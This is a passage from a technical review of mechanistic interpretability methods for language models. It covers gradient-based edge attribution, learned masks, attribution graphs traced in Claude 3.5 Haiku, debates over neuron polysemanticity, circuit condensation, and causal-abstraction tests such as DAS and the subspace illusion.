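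EAP-IG needs a forward and a backward pass at each of the m points. Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default in their toolkit. EAP-IG's scores are still estimates, and according to Khadka, the original EAP-IG paper found that they correlate only weakly with the true effects of edges. Researchers therefore use the scores to rank edges and then test the resulting circuit with real patches.

Several variants change how the method obtains the gradient. EAP-GP replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the model to avoid flat regions. Seth and colleagues estimate that it needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG, while Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, cite a figure of about five times. Another variant, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), aims to make circuits vary less when the researcher draws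 new prompts, with the same amount of computation as EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues place AtP* (Kramár and colleagues, 2024) in the same family of gradient-based estimates.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the activation difference but changes the rules of the backward pass. It derives from layerwise relevance propagation, an older technique that uses special rules to assign credit through a network's nonlinear steps. RelP needs the same number of runs as EAP, so it should take about as much compute. Seth and colleagues class their version as a research tool because they have validated it only on the indirect-object task in GPT-2.

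### Learning which edges to keep

Edge pruning turns the search into a training problem. Each edge gets a mask value α between 0 and 1 and carries α times its usual value plus (1 − α) times its corrupted value. The model's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the masks to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. The researcher then rounds every mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with 1 form the circuit. Because training adjusts all the masks together, it can account for combinations of edges that patching one edge at a time misses.

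Each training step takes a forward and a backward pass, and a run may have thousands of steps. The penalty controls the circuit's size only indirectly, so a researcher who wants a smaller circuit has to raise the penalty and train again. When Conmy and colleagues adapted an older masking method for comparison with ACDC, they used more than 30 penalty strengths. Arora and colleagues say that such training is also often unstable and needs a lot of tuning.

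Their method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), drops the penalty and learns one ranking for circuits of every size. Each training step draws a random budget k and shifts all the components' scores by the same amount until the mask values add up to k. With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The shift keeps the components in the same order, so every smaller circuit lies inside the larger ones. They estimate that training the older kinds of mask across a range of sizes takes about 50 times as much compute as one MAttr run. They also prove that a single step of MAttr training gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Further training can correct the ranking by testing it on the model.

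Backup heads are a particular problem for any search that scores components separately. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report that patching the name movers in GPT-2 small had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. Ranking heads by these scores would put the backups above the name movers, even though the name movers normally perform the task. When they averaged over runs that also held later components at their clean values, which prevents backups from taking over, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

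Their search method, JuntaLearner, applies this idea to sets of heads. It draws sets at random, patches each set as a whole, and makes the heads in high-scoring sets more likely to be drawn again. The sets start large, to reveal joint effects, and shrink during training. The computation needed depends on how many sets it tries, not on how many heads the model has. On five tasks in models of up to 8 billion parameters, removing the heads it ranked highest disrupted the task more than removing those chosen by gradient-based methods. It did at least as well as patching every head individually. The experiments covered only attention heads, so they don't show how well the method would find a circuit that runs mainly through MLP blocks.

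The main approaches compare as follows:

| Method | How it judges an edge or component | Cost for one behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | A real patch | One forward pass per edge and prompt pair |
| ACDC | A real patch, with earlier removals still in place | One forward pass per edge tested, with each pass covering a set of prompts |
| EAP | Activation difference × gradient | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
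| EAP-IG | Activation difference × average gradient | A forward and a backward pass at each of m points |
| RelP | As EAP, with altered backward rules | Probably close to EAP |
| Edge pruning | A trained mask | A forward and a backward pass per training step, often thousands, repeated for other circuit sizes |
| MAttr | A trained ranking | As for one run of edge pruning, but covering all sizes |

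### Training a policy to search

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka tested whether a search procedure could carry over from one behaviour to another. The method, MechRL, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy (a network that chooses each action) to prune the graph of GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first reduces the 32,000 edges to 3,000 candidates. At each step, the policy can stop, remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, or remove all the remaining edges that lead out of one component. One run of the model then evaluates the edges that remain.

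Faithfulness here is 1 − KL/KL₀, where KL is the circuit's divergence from the full model and KL₀ is the divergence with every edge cut. A circuit whose output matches the full model's scores 1, and one with no edges scores 0. The policy receives a reward for removing edges and a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours: four variants each of the indirect-object task, comparing years, and completing the documentation of a Python function. He then froze the policy and ran it on seven new behaviours. Faithfulness was 0.997 for choosing a gendered pronoun, but only 0.826 for a simple syllogism. After brief extra training on the syllogism, faithfulness rose to 0.92 and the circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290. Policies trained from scratch on the new behaviours, for more than twice as long, still kept circuits typically 1.65 times larger.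 This is fair evidence that the policy had learned something general about pruning.

The policy started with EAP-IG's ranking, but between 30% and 50% of the edges it kept were ones that EAP-IG would have left out of a circuit of the same size. On nine of the ten behaviours compared, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful as the one made from EAP-IG's top edges.

MechRL is not yet competitive as a practical search method. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours, including one with 211 edges for the indirect-object task, where the policy's circuit had 1,123. Running the policy takes about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, while ACDC averaged about 8,300. But training the policy took around 600,000 passes, so it would have to handle roughly 100 behaviours before it used less compute than ACDC overall. The extra training that gives its best circuits takes another 40,000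 passes per behaviour, which removes the saving. Khadka claims no saving in total compute.

The initial cut to 3,000 edges also limits which circuits the policy can find. Khadka left out induction, the copying of a repeated sequence, because its circuit in GPT-2 small is so spread out that he would have needed about 16,000 candidate edges.

### How a threshold sets the size of a circuit

Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for the circuit that language models use to distinguish animate from inanimate things. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by a word like "storm". They studied GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

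The prompts were sentence pairs built from nouns and verbs that a language model generated. Of 20,000 pairs, a second model rated 16,305 as plausible, and only these were kept. Patching compares the two prompts in a pair position by position, so their tokens have to line up. Only 9,532 pairs had a key noun and verb that were single tokens in all four models, and the rest were dropped. Each model gave the expected preference on both sentences in slightly less than half of the remaining pairs, and only those went into its search. The circuits therefore describe only how the models handle pairs they get right.

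The answers also had to be single tokens. No single noun is the right continuation, so Punzo and colleagues took the average logit of more than 400 animate nouns minus that of a similar number of inanimate ones. This allows many right answers, but each must still be a single token. Arora and colleagues trained a version of MAttr on scores for whole responses, but it finds which differences in weights between two versions of a model are responsible for a behaviour, so it does not return a circuit of edges. Seth and colleagues include two methods that need only clean prompts, without matched counterparts. One learns a mask, and the other splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the model.

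For each model, Punzo and colleagues ranked the edges using 500 pairs and tested circuits of increasing size on the remaining pairs. They chose the smallest circuit tested that reached 85% faithfulness, which here means recovering 85% of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores.

| Model | Edges in the chosen circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 86% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 88% |
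| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 92% |

The size of each circuit depends on the threshold as well as on the model. A threshold of 95% would have given larger circuits from the same rankings. The tested sizes were also further apart at the upper end, which is probably why the Llama circuit overshot to 92%, and a slightly smaller one might have passed. Percentages can also mislead when comparing circuit sizes. The Qwen circuit contains more than twice as many edges as Gemma's, but because Qwen has many more edges in total, this is only 1.74% of the model's edges, against 7–13% for the others.

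Although thousands of edges are needed to reproduce the behaviour, corrupting just the top 20 brought faithfulness below 10% in every model. In Qwen it fell to 1.5%, while the most damaging of the other 20-edge sets left it at 58%.

Punzo and colleagues also deleted each circuit and searched again, and found almost nothing in what remained. They take this as evidence that the models have no strong backup circuit. However, the test could have missed one, because one of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP block. A backup circuit that also relied on this connection would have failed along with the original. The circuits were also partly specific to the prompts used to find them, and failed when both the sentences and the expected answers changed.

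The search produced a list of edges with scores. Punzo and colleagues had to run separate analyses to find out what the components do. Differences between the verbs were already visible in the earliest layer, and the first MLP block seemed to pass this information on without directly favouring either kind of noun. Later MLP blocks contributed most to favouring one kind over the other. The attention heads attended to much the same words in both sentences of a pair, so the difference probably lies in the information the heads carry. The researchers based this account on inspecting activations by hand and call it preliminary.

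## Circuits built from learned features and from single neurons

A circuit made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks leaves a lot unexplained. Punzo and colleagues' search picked out the first MLP block, but in GPT-2 small that block contains 3,072 neurons, and the search did not show what they do. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller units because a head or MLP block plays many unrelated roles across the text a model handles. Knowing that a block matters for one prompt doesn't show which of those roles the model is using.

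The natural smaller unit is the neuron, which outputs a single number. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the smallest case, where two features share one dimension. Suppose a single number h equals f₁ − f₂, and both features are usually zero. When only one feature is active, ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 1 input in 10,000. The network can therefore store both with little error if it reads them with something like a ReLU. A linear readout would miss at least half of each feature's variance.

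But polysemantic neurons don't prove that features overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that two features can have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. If each direction lies at 45° to the same two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though there is no superposition.

### Features as nodes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a very large set. It is meant to recover the features whatever their directions. In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues used these features as the nodes of what they called sparse feature circuits. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, much as attribution patching does for whole components, and kept the features with the largest effects. They also treated whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct as a node. They used the circuits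 to remove spurious features from a classifier.

SAE features describe the activations at one point in the model. An MLP block may lie between one set of features and the next, and because the block is nonlinear, the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this by learning to reproduce the block's output from its input, using sparse features in place of the block's neurons. The connections from one transcoder's features to those of the next transcoder can then be linear.

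### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed their method on an 18-layer model. In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. The result is an attribution graph, which traces how the model produced one token on one prompt. It is therefore narrower than the circuits in earlier sections, which cover a whole task. The procedure runs as follows:

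1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The estimated MLP output at layer 3, for example, is W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + W₃a₃, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers and the W's are learned matrices.
2. Use these estimates in place of the MLP outputs, which gives a replacement model.
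3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt. Fix the replacement model's attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at the values from this run, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream.
4. Wherever the transcoder's estimate differs from the real MLP output, add an error node equal to the difference.
5. Compute the edges. An edge's value is the source feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of all the linear paths from it to the target.
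6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
7. Group features that play similar roles, by hand, into what the researchers call supernodes.
8. Return to the original model, change the activations of one group, and check whether the other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

To illustrate how the edges work with made-up numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If other features contribute 1.5 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4, and the feature becomes active if that total is above its threshold. The features account for seven eighths of the input, and the rest comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

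Without the corrections in steps 3 and 4, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases. On Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had a reconstruction error of about 22%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

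With the corrections, the output matches the original exactly, but only because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models work in the same way. It holds on the prompt used to build the graph, but the models may respond differently once someone changes a feature, so the method needs the final check on the original model.

Pruning makes the graph easier to read but less complete. Ameisen and colleagues measured completeness as the share of input to the important nodes that came from features kept in the graph, rather than from error nodes or deleted features. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes (the default setting) scored 0.70, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. More typical graphs still have hundreds of nodes after pruning, so the researchers group the nodes.

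### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. In the first, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The second consisted of direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

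The researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them in the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original values, which is a stronger intervention than removing the features.

| Change to Haiku | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall, "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
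| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall, "Texas" barely changes | — |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | — | Words that aren't capitals |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | — | Sacramento |

The last row is the most informative. Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt. The answer changed to California's capital, even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". A component that merely supported the word "Austin" would not have produced this result. The swap also worked with some places that aren't US states, but sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can use the state as an intermediate step, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through that step rather than the shortcut.

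During these tests, Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed features' outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on a feature before that layer is bound to agree with the graph. This makes such effects weaker evidence than they look. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important check.

They used the same approach to study how Haiku writes rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Steering at other tokens had no such effect in the poem they tested. They found features for planned words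 in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even then the account covers only a small fraction of the mechanism. The figure of a quarter is their informal judgement, not a success rate on a fixed set of prompts.

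The more systematic tests in *Circuit Tracing* gave moderately good results. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the 18-layer model and compared the effects on later features with the influence scores in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean identical ordering). They also made the same change in the original model and in the prompt-specific substitute, and compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the disagreement grew considerably over later layers. So the graphs are more reliable for a feature's nearby effects than for a long chain of steps.

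The cross-layer design makes graphs easier to read but can hide steps in the original model's computation. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country, a graph built with separate transcoders for each layer had a path through seven Copenhagen features in succession. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1 and hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another. If the original model has such a chain, the shorter path misdescribes its computation.

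Fixing the attention patterns has a larger drawback, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". An induction head attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" the first time, but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" made the model output "Sally". Path patching on whole heads would have been more informative, because it can trace a signal into a head's query, as Wang and colleagues did with the S-inhibition heads.

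The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on the tokens after "B" but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they matter. The standard perturbation tests would not have exposed this gap because they also hold attention fixed.

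Error nodes can hide a computation entirely. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, which it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. That is a weakness for anyone who wants to use the graphs to study unusual inputs.

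The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain a made-up answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but once suppressed, they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which are the kind of matched pairs that ordinary patching uses and this method was meant to avoid.

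A feature's label can be misleading too, because features with nearly the same label can be active on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, though many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". Each was active in only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders divided the contexts more finely among features.

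The researchers could test their feature labels more strictly in arithmetic, because they could run every sum of two numbers below 100. They had labelled one feature as indicating that the sum ends in 5, based on the text where it was active, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two descriptions fit many of the same examples but place the feature at different steps of the calculation. Such mistakes would be harder to catch in less orderly topics.

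Shi and colleagues raise a related problem with scoring features by their descriptions. A description can predict when a feature is active even if the model doesn't use that feature. They cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Without an intervention on the feature, a good description is therefore weak evidence that the feature has a place in a circuit.

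### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons have the advantage of belonging to the original model, so a graph of neurons needs no trained substitute for the MLP blocks. Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with two kinds of transcoder, setting weak neuron activations to zero to make the rest easier to interpret. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on all their measures.

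Arora, Wu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2026 paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a circuit needn't include a large share of a model's neurons. The finding concerns how many neurons a behaviour needs, so it could be true even if each neuron had several meanings.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons don't have several unrelated meanings. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which helped to popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are from his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. A pole appears to be one end of a neuron's range, as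 these neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron with a different job at each end would then count as two poles with one job each.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He explains other puzzling neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related uses one after another. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a large language model, he found another that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated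 the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

Press reports contrasted these results with Cammarata's work at OpenAI in 2023, when he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The 90% figure comes from a much newer model, and Mowshowitz warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, a new estimate for GPT-2 XL itself. Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, but the greater uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning.

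Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote two of the patching studies described earlier, objected to the definition. According to IBTimes UK, he thought the essay's standard for a single meaning was too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Cammarata does argue that when a neuron has two or three meanings, researchers should treat them as a group, because the network handles them as similar. But an ingenious researcher could probably find something in common among almost any set of examples, so a proposed meaning is more convincing when it correctly predicts new cases, as "V shape" does for flames.

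Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. They classified neurons by their role in the computation, to try to avoid arguments over meaning. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". They report that a majority of neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. This claim is more cautious than the essay's 90% and concerns a different model.

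They also tested whether weak activations matter. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which is small but not negligible. If the original loss were 2, for example, it would rise by 0.058, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) would rise by about 6%. The result supports focusing on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

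AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model judged with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which seldom has anything to do with a given neuron, so even a vague description might do well. In a harder simulation test, Tigges and colleagues disabled a neuron, then used its description to predict its activation on each token. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is better evidence that a description captures what the rest of the model uses, at least when the neuron is highly active.

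Nanda also objects, according to the Hindustan Times report, that even an accurate description of each neuron's main job doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that detects pointed objects might contribute to something quite different when it fires together with other neurons. The layer 10 neurons that Hanna and colleagues studied are a small example, since those neurons compared years only in combination. Neurons that are easier to interpret would make the nodes of a circuit easier to understand, but researchers would still have to find out how the neurons work together.

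### Training models to have smaller circuits

All these methods analyse models that have already been trained. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, so once a search has isolated the part of the model that performs a task, there are fewer paths to trace. Greater sparsity made the models less capable for their size. The circuits were also found in small, specially trained models, and Gao and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that the approach could help to explain ordinary ones.

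*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an ordinary model and trains it to perform one chosen behaviour through fewer connections. The nodes are again whole heads and MLP blocks. Each round ranks the remaining edges with EAP-IG and removes up to 30% of them, replacing their signals with values from a corrupted prompt. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining edges. The procedure keeps the cut if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on unrelated text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

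Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, on average by a factor of 8.1. The same search without any training gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. The gains varied a good deal by behaviour:

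| Behaviour | Average reduction compared with EAP-IG | Accuracy with all edges | Condensed circuit removed | Same number of random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.7× | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Repeating a sequence | 18.2× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1× | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Python documentation | 2.7× | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

On the indirect-object task, 0.52 is close to chance, because the model chooses between two names. The condensed circuits ranged from 3 to 1,976 edges. These counts can't be compared with the 32,000-edge graph of GPT-2 small in the previous section, because Senthil Kumar treats each layer's attention input as a single receiver and so starts with 2,041 edges. The counts also exclude the computation inside each component and in the adapter.

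Small circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones. Wang and colleagues could only sample the subsets of their 26 heads, but a circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets. Senthil Kumar tested every subset in 19 runs whose circuits were small enough. In 11 of them, no smaller subset was sufficient, and most of the others had one to three unnecessary edges. He also removed edges in pairs in 48 runs. Every circuit, even one with only 3 edges, contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects.

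The training raised perplexity by a median of 9% on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that the procedure did not use. This is more than the limit that the method enforces on its own test text. Condensing one behaviour did not make the other three easier to locate, so a researcher would have to train a separate adapter for each behaviour.

It is harder to establish whether a condensed circuit describes the original model. Senthil Kumar's evidence is fairly encouraging for outputs, although two models can produce the same outputs by different means. The circuit gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. It also predicted the original model's mistakes better than an EAP-IG circuit of the same size in 10 of the 11 cases he could compare. He trained the adapter to match the original's full output distribution instead of the correct answers, which discourages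 it from learning the task afresh.

In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit contained 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named in their circuit. An EAP-IG circuit matched for accuracy contained 25 of the 26, plus 36 others. The condensed circuit included all three name movers but only five of the eight backups, which do little unless the name movers fail.

Senthil Kumar then altered the signal that the S-inhibition heads are supposed to carry. If the published account is right, this should switch the model's answer to the other name. It did so in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2, so the account fits the condensed model better than the model it was written to explain. Training may have removed other routes to the answer, in which case the 93% figure overstates how well the account fits the original GPT-2.

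## What theory says a causal test can establish

Senthil Kumar's last experiment was stricter than an ordinary patch because it tested a prediction of how the output would change. Causal abstraction is a theory built around such predictions. In this theory, an explanation is a small algorithm, and researchers test it by checking whether the network responds to internal changes as the algorithm would.

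### Swapping one variable in the algorithm and the network

Geiger and colleagues set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Suppose that a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The researcher also has to propose which activation holds S.

The test needs two inputs. On the base input, (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. On the source input, (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If the algorithm runs on the base input but with S set to 9, its answer is 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but overwrites the proposed activation with its value from (4, 5, 6). The network should answer 12. An answer of 15 would mean the activation had carried over the source's whole total, and 6 would mean the swap had no effect.

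This operation is called an interchange intervention. It is the same operation as an activation patch, but now a hypothesis says what the output should become:

network(base, activation from source) = algorithm(base, S from source)

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree on every swap under consideration, including swaps of several variables at once. Large models rarely match a simple algorithm on every swap, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate abstraction. Researchers measure this by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

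A single swap is weak evidence because different hypotheses can predict the same output. In the example above, if the network added b and c first, swapping in that sum would also give 12 (1 + 11). If it added a and c first, the swap would again give 12 (2 + 10). The source input (4, 6, 10) separates the three hypotheses. The output would be 13 if the network adds a and b first, 17 if it adds b and c first, and 16 if it adds a and c first.

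Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces activations in ways that should not change the behaviour if the hypothesis is correct. If only the sum of a and b matters, replacing the activation of S on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 8) should leave the answer at 6. Any part of the network that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can take its value from a random input. The researcher makes all the permitted replacements together and measures how much of the original performance remains. A hypothesis that permits few replacements can pass too easily. For example, the claim that an activation depends on every detail of the input permits no replacements, so performance cannot drop.

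### Learning which direction to swap

The example assumed that one activation holds only S, but a network may spread S over several neurons. Suppose one neuron holds S + 2c, another holds 2S − c, and the next layer recovers the total by adding three fifths of the first to one fifth of the second. The neurons then hold 9 and 3 on the base input, and 21 and 12 on the source input. Swapping only the first neuron gives 13.2, and swapping only the second gives 7.8. To get 12, the researcher has to change both neurons together along the direction in which S varies, which sets each of them to 15.

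Distributed alignment search (DAS), also from Geiger and colleagues, finds such directions by training:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions the variable should occupy.
2. Apply an adjustable rotation to the layer's activations, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of neurons.
3. For many pairs of inputs, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's.
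5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that were not used in training.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

new activation = base activation + (p_source − p_base) × v

where p is how far an activation extends along v. The training rewards only the right output. It doesn't check whether the network uses that direction when nobody is intervening.

### The subspace illusion

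Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. For a patch along a direction to work, the two prompts must differ along it, and a change along it must be able to affect the output. A learned direction can get these properties from two unrelated sources. One is a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The other is a dormant direction, which barely differs between the prompts but would affect the output if something changed it. Their construction adds the two:

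v = (disconnected + dormant) / √2

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the base values and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced the third unit's base value with its source value, even though the patch left that unit unchanged.

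An MLP block has plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal from Wang and colleagues' circuit in the MLP block of layer 8. This block lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. The patches were meant to make the model prefer the wrong name:

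| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the block's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction after a similar cut | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would leave the two names level on average. Patching the direction in the MLP block had a large effect, even though patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect vanished when its disconnected part was removed. The block might contain two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but find it implausible, because they expect such directions in every MLP block between two communicating components. They also show that a weight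 edit can exploit the same kind of dormant route, so a successful edit does not necessarily mean that the fact was stored in the edited weights.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the directions in which activations vary across inputs need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that the model really uses can have a disconnected part.

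Wu and colleagues illustrate this by applying the check from the table to the third unit of the copying network. Without its disconnected part, the direction (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. The check thus appears to reject the only unit that copies the input to the output. But this figure comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the unit passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector that points the same way as the third unit's shortened vector. So the check still can't separate the two in this example, which supports a weaker version of their objection.

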